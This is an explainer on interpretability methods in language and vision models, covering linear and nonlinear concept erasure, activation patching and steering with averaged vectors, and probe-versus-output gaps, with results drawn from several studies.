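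### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

Two structures can have the same centroid and still differ in other ways. In the earlier example, where the sentences of the two structures lie on different axes, both centroids are (0, 0), so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE would change nothing. A simple nonlinear rule can still identify the structure every time by checking which coordinate is zero.

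He and colleagues show how much information can remain in practice. They applied LEACE to image embeddings, the vectors that vision models compute for whole images, using face photographs from the CelebA dataset labeled with attributes such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They then trained new classifiers and measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

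| Classifier trained after LEACE | AUROC in four vision models |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new data | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new data | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first result follows from the theorem, so it provides no evidence about new data. The last result shows that most of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

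In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) examine how to remove a label from vectors so that no classifier can recover it. They train an encoder network to turn each vector into a new one, and a decoder network to reconstruct the original from the new vector and the label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the new vector and the label. If the dependence disappears completely and the reconstruction is perfect, the new vector keeps all the information in the original except the label. Training isn't guaranteed to reach this point, but the method removed labels such as gender from text embeddings more effectively than earlier methods.

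Their proof also assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the vector. POS templates probably violate this assumption. If most of the sentences that fit one template are about people handling things with care, that theme helps predict the template. No method could then remove all information about the template and still keep all of the content. The violation may matter little when the dependence is weak, since small departures from independence had only small effects in simulations by Simai and colleagues.

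### Removing one property and keeping a correlated one

He and colleagues prove that even linear removal runs into a conflict when two properties are correlated. Consider again a dataset in which four fifths of the passive sentences are long, but only one fifth of the active ones are. We want to remove the passive and keep length. Let Z be 1 for passive sentences and 0 for active ones, and let W be 1 for long sentences and 0 for short ones. Suppose that the vectors still contain the score W − 0.6Z after the removal:

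| Score W − 0.6Z | Passive (Z = 1) | Active (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Long (W = 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Short (W = 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Passive and active sentences have the same average score, as linear guardedness requires. But among both long and short sentences, passive ones score 0.6 lower than active ones. Anyone who knows a sentence's length can therefore tell from its score whether it is passive.

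We could use W alone as the score. Passive and active sentences of the same length then get the same score, but the overall averages are 0.8 for passive sentences and 0.2 for active ones, so linear guardedness fails. For any score that ignores the passive within each length, the averages for passive and active sentences differ by 0.6 times the gap between its scores for long and short sentences. The averages are therefore equal only if the score doesn't distinguish long sentences from short ones.

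He and colleagues prove this for any two associated binary labels, W and Z. If the vectors keep a linear signal for W, no method can linearly guard Z both overall and within each value of W. The conflict comes from the goal itself, so a better method than LEACE wouldn't avoid it.

Preventing linear classifiers from recovering a label across the whole dataset doesn't ensure that they can't recover it within groups of sentences, even if the label and the groups aren't associated. LEACE removes a single direction for a binary label such as active or passive, but the passive might shift the vectors of long sentences along one direction and those of short sentences along another.

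### How large is the effect?

On the CelebA images, the researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes, removing one and keeping the other. After LEACE, they measured how well a classifier given the second attribute could detect the first among images that matched on the second. For CLIP, one of the four vision models, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.579, rising to 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs. The linear conflict between removing one attribute and keeping the other is therefore real but modest on these images. Using the better of a linear classifier and a neural network gave an AUROC of 0.900, so most of the remaining information was nonlinear.

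They also studied 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, where the two properties were much more strongly associated. The property to keep was a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the one to remove was the presence of a chest tube. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The table gives results for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs.

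| AUROC | Before removal | After LEACE | After the task-conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear or neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made pneumothorax much harder for a linear classifier to detect but barely affected the neural network's ability to detect it, so the embeddings still contained this information. The tube also remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A common check would have missed this, because the best classifier without access to the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. That comparison makes it look as if the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

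The last column shows TC-LEACE, the researchers' own task-conditional version. It makes the averages for images with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis but lets the overall averages differ. This requires removing at most two directions, and the same formula applies to every image, so it can be used without knowing the diagnosis. TC-LEACE avoided 76 per cent of the loss in linear pneumothorax detection while leaving the tube about as detectable as LEACE did. On CelebA it helped mainly with strongly associated pairs, and the average gain over all pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

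In the table, TC-LEACE hides the tube from a linear classifier within each diagnosis slightly less well than LEACE does, though this is the one thing it should do better. This is probably sampling error, because only about 100 of the images used for fitting had a tube but no pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted both methods on the embeddings they were going to release, a linear classifier scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

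The researchers also tested a removal that depends on the label. It subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, which includes much of the difference between a collapsed and a healthy lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this subtracts too much and creates a new difference between images with and without a tube. In three models, this made the tube easier to detect within each diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUROC from 0.80–0.88 to 0.88–0.95.

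### What carries over to sentence centroids

The proofs don't depend on images, so they also apply to sentence vectors. The conflict between POS templates and length is as strong as possible because every template has a fixed length. The average over all seven-word sentences is an average of template averages, so if LEACE makes all the template averages equal, it also makes the averages for all lengths equal. Removing templates this way also removes length, so a fall in similarity could be due to the loss of either one.

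A version of the task-conditional method could separate the effect of template from that of sentence length. Researchers would make template averages equal only among templates with the same number of words. With 96 templates and five lengths, this would remove at most 91 dimensions and leave the differences between lengths in place. If sentences with the same template then no longer resembled each other more than they resembled other sentences of the same length, length couldn't explain the change.

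We need to test how large these effects are in sentence vectors. The image embeddings had 768 entries, far fewer than the template vectors, and the researchers had thousands of images to fit each removal. We also don't know how strongly templates are associated with particular meanings, or how much nonlinear information about templates sentence vectors contain. To find out, researchers could fit one removal for all sentences, then train a linear classifier and a small neural network on the altered vectors and test both on sentences not used in the fitting.

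## Does the model use what the centroid captures?

Belinkov cautions that a model may not use the information a probe finds, and the same caution applies to similarity scores. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4), where the first number encodes the sentence's topic and the second its template, and no later layer uses the second number. A probe could recover the template perfectly, and removing the template's centroid would change which sentences look similar, but changing the second number would not affect the text the model writes.

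To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers change its hidden states while it runs and look at the output. An averaged vector c can enter a hidden state h in three ways:

| Intervention | New hidden state | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (activation patching) | c | whether later layers can work with the average instead of the original |
| Shift (steering) | h + λc | whether moving along c changes the output as expected |
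| Removal (ablation) | h minus its projection onto c | whether the output suffers without the component |

Almost any large change to the hidden states can make a model's output worse, so worse output alone is weak evidence that the model uses what the centroid captures. A specific change in the output, such as the right word appearing in the right language, is much stronger evidence, because a random disturbance would hardly ever produce it.

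In the DeepSeek-V3 study, Acevedo and colleagues removed centroids only from recorded vectors, so they didn't test what the model would write without them. The evidence on whether models use what a centroid captures therefore comes from other averages.

### Inserting a concept averaged over languages

The closest test of a semantic centroid uses single words. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations and a sixth word to translate. They ran the model on two such prompts, for instance one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and one to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

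- Up to layer 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layer 12 to about 16, it wrote "limone", the Italian for "lemon".
- After that, it wrote "libro", the Italian for "book".

So at this position, the model determines the output language a few layers before the concept. This is compatible with a concept of BOOK that all languages share, but it would also happen if the model had separate German and French concepts of BOOK and a separate way of translating between each pair of languages.

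To decide between the two, Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states at the word for "book" in five translation prompts. The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the target languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the five vectors at each layer and inserted the averages at the French word for "lemon", from a chosen layer onwards.

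The model assigned a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" when the insertion began at any layer from 0 to 15. Later insertions came too late, because the last token had already taken in the relevant information from the word. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the average did slightly better than hidden states from a single German-to-Italian prompt, though the researchers plot the probabilities without giving exact numbers. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples brought no such gain, so the gain depends on mixing languages. Five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same improvement.

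The additive model predicts this if the languages share a concept. Dumas and his co-authors argue that if each language had its own concept, the average would be an incoherent mixture and translation would suffer.

That last step isn't certain. Insertion shows that later layers can use what the languages have in common, but not how much of each vector is shared. Suppose BOOK is (1, 0) in German and (0, 1) in Dutch, and later layers detect it by adding the two numbers. The average, (0.5, 0.5), also adds up to 1, so it works as well as either original even though the originals are at right angles.

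The main comparison is also flawed. One of the five source words was Chinese, the language of the answer, so a fifth of the inserted vector came from the word the model had to write. The single German prompt had no such advantage. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers inserted averages that included no English prompts and had the model write English definitions. They used a separate embedding model to score each definition by its similarity to dictionary definitions. These definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when it saw the English word, or better.

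### The same test during training

In *When Meanings Meet* (January 2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the insertion to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns and averaged over 42 language pairs, always leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. They checked the whole word the model wrote, whereas the 2024 translation study measured only the probability of the first token.

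Inserting the average worked early in training. For most language pairs, it gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones at almost every stage. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the training total. If the model had first built separate concepts for each language and merged them later, inserting the early averages should have failed.

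As a control, Körner and colleagues inserted vectors from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. These vectors did best at first when the answer was in English, but for Chinese and Russian answers they did no better than the averages and sometimes worse. Vectors from a single well-learned language can therefore carry a usable concept too, so averaging isn't essential.

The researchers also had native speakers check the outputs. Some of the apparent improvement came from a change in which meaning the model chose. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without the insertion, the model sometimes wrote "avocado", and with it the model wrote "attorney", the expected answer. It also translated the French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged into English. The inserted vector had resolved an ambiguity in the French word without making the model better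 at translating.

This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, but it supports the idea behind semantic centroids. The words for a lawyer in Polish, Finnish and Chinese don't also mean an avocado, so the unwanted meaning is specific to a few languages and averaging reduces it. Wrong answers were more often related to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt", than completely wrong.

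For the rarest words, however, insertion produced more errors than ordinary translation from French or Spanish. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on English text that accidentally included a little of other languages, vectors from the English copying prompts generally worked better than the averages. Both studies cover only single nouns, so they don't show whether a model can use an average that represents who did what to whom.

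### Shifting the language of an answer

In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested language centroids in InternVL3.5-14B, one of the models in which centring had made translations stand out from unrelated sentences. For Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, they computed centroids from the last prompt token of 512 examples and defined the shift

d = |μ_L| (μ_EN − μ_L) / |μ_EN − μ_L|

where μ_L is the centroid of language L and μ_EN that of English. The vector d points towards English and is as long as L's own centroid. They added 0.05 d to the hidden states of text tokens in each of layers 14 to 27 while the model described 200 images per language.

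Every answer came out in English. A second experiment kept this shift and subtracted 0.10 d in layers 29 to 39 to bring back the original language. Coverage in the table is the share of an image's labelled objects that the answer mentions.

| | Japanese | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage without any shift | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Coverage after the shift to English | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
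| Answers in the original language after the reverse shift | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage after the reverse shift | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The first shift looks like what a separable language component would do, since it changed the language and kept most of the content. But the researchers only shifted answers towards English in the middle layers, and a disturbed model might fall back on English because it dominates the training data of many models. Turning Japanese answers into Korean ones would be harder to explain that way.

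The shift was also larger than it sounds. Zheng and his co-authors put it at about 0.3 per cent of the hidden-state norm, but this seems to be the figure for one layer, and the shifts accumulate over 14 layers. A shift of 5 per cent of the centroid's length equals 0.3 per cent of a hidden state's length only if hidden states are about 15 times as long as the centroid, but the similarity results for the same model suggest that the centroid makes up most of a typical vector. A few tokens with enormous hidden states may have dominated the average norm, in which case ordinary tokens moved by up to about 4 per cent of their length per layer.

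### Why the reverse shift didn't restore the answers

Average coverage fell from 0.52 with no shift to 0.08 after the reverse shift. No strength the researchers tried recovered both the language and the content. At 0.025 d or less, no answers returned to the original language. At 0.20 d, most did, but coverage was nearly zero.

Some of this follows from how layers work. Suppose a layer adds f(h) to the hidden state h. If we add d before the layer and subtract it afterwards, the result is

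h + d + f(h + d) − d = h + f(h + d)

instead of the original h + f(h). The two are equal only if the layer computes the same thing with and without d. But if d determines the language of the answer, some layers must respond to it, and their responses remain after we subtract d. A centroid can therefore be a separate term in a vector at one layer without being separable from the computation that follows.

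Zheng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers lose or redirect information that a later shift can't recover. Loss seems unlikely, because the English answers still mentioned about 54 per cent of the objects. More likely, the middle layers had already prepared an English answer, and the reverse shift pushed the model away from English words without preparing Japanese ones.

The reverse shift may also have done damage itself. It was twice as strong relative to the centroid, and 22 per cent of Japanese answers and 54 per cent of Vietnamese answers were degenerate. Applying it to a model that hadn't undergone the first shift would show how much of the collapse it causes alone, but the researchers report no such test.

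### When a mean difference steers the wrong way

Language may be an unusually easy property to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (February 2026) tests difference-in-means vectors on 36 sets of questions about behaviours and attitudes. One set, on impatience, offers choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each of 250 training questions, Llama 2-7B-Chat processes one version that ends with the answer showing the behaviour and one that ends with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at layer 13.

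On average, adding this vector raised the score of the intended answer relative to the other one. But it had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions, with the proportion ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. The first is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The second, called d′, measures how well the two classes separate along the vector:

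d′ = distance between the class averages / typical spread within a class

If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it describes few individual examples well.

These measures are useful for comparing behaviours, but raising them doesn't necessarily improve the vector. The thesis also tests six other kinds of training prompt, some of which add instructions or worked examples that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Several of these made the differences much more similar to one another. With some, averages of only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. But no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. A likely reason is that the same instruction appeared in every positive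 example, so the differences shared the effect of the instruction as well as that of the behaviour.

Steering vectors for the same behaviour, computed from different kinds of prompt, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Quite different directions can therefore have similar effects on the output, so a centroid that steers a model successfully may not be the model's only or main representation of the property.

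### Information that the output doesn't reflect

A model can also encode a grammatical relation and still answer as if it didn't. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is, a pattern linguists call subject control. A model that picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, September 2026) compared models' answers with linear probes on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of them with subject control. The table shows two of the largest gaps for subject control, where guessing would give 0.5.

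| Model and task | Model's answers | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, answering questions | 0.250 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct, choosing a paraphrase | 0.583 | 1.000 |

The first gap is larger but less convincing. The main verb determines the right answer, so a probe can succeed by detecting "promise" without detecting who leaves. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs absent from the probes' training data, those for the 14-billion-parameter model still worked, but those for the smaller models depended heavily on the verb. The second gap is therefore better evidence, although it comes from 24 sentences and the best probe among many layers and combinations of tokens.

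Shifting hidden states along the probe's direction had no effect on the answers, but replacing the hidden states about ten layers later improved question answering on subject control by 0.37. Lu and her co-authors conclude that, after instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions), this information can affect the output only at a later layer than the one where the probe detects it best.

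This matters for choosing where to intervene with a centroid. In DeepSeek-V3, paraphrases look most alike in the central layers, but changing the semantic centroid there may not affect the text. Even if one shift fails, the model may still use the property. The probe's direction came from an optimised classifier, and shifting along the difference between class averages at the same layer might have worked.

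### Overlapping vectors for validity and plausibility

If a model uses overlapping directions for two properties, removing the centroid for one will also affect the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studies two properties that differ much as structure and meaning do. An argument's validity depends only on its form, while the plausibility of its conclusion depends on facts about the world. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, even though its conclusion is false.

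Models tend to confuse validity with plausibility. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with an implausible one. The researchers summarise such gaps in a content effect, which is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to accuracy and 1 if it fully determines the model's judgements. This model's content effect was 0.348, but it fell to 0.096 when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

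They then computed one difference-in-means vector for validity and one for plausibility from the hidden states just before the answer. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The validity vector's cosines with vectors for two unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless requests, ranged from −0.17 to 0.13. At a cosine of 0.6, projecting out the plausibility vector would remove 36 per cent of the validity vector's squared length.

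A correlation in the data could produce such an overlap, so the researchers used equal numbers of plausible and implausible conclusions for the same forms of argument. But they grouped the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, which brings back some of the correlation. From Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies, we can work out that about two thirds of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with just over a third of those it called invalid.

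This can't fully explain the overlap. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step, its content effect was only 0.014, so plausible conclusions were about equally common in both groups, yet the vectors still overlapped strongly. The overlap therefore seems to be in the model and not only in the data.

It is less clear what the two vectors have in common. The researchers compared them only in late layers, where adding or subtracting a vector flipped more than three quarters of the answers. In those layers the model is about to write "valid" or "true", so both vectors may contain a general signal for a favourable verdict. The control tasks don't rule this out, because neither involves judging whether something is correct. A third task that does, such as checking spelling, would be a better comparison.

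The model uses whatever the plausibility and validity vectors share. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector flipped most judgements of validity, and the validity vector did the same to judgements of plausibility. Across ten models and several prompts, a higher cosine similarity between the two vectors correlated with a larger content effect.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias with another difference between centroids. They subtracted the average hidden state in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent. They interpret this as disentangling validity from plausibility. But the vector contains everything that differs between the two tasks, including their instructions, so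 it may work mainly by making the model treat the question more firmly as one about logic.
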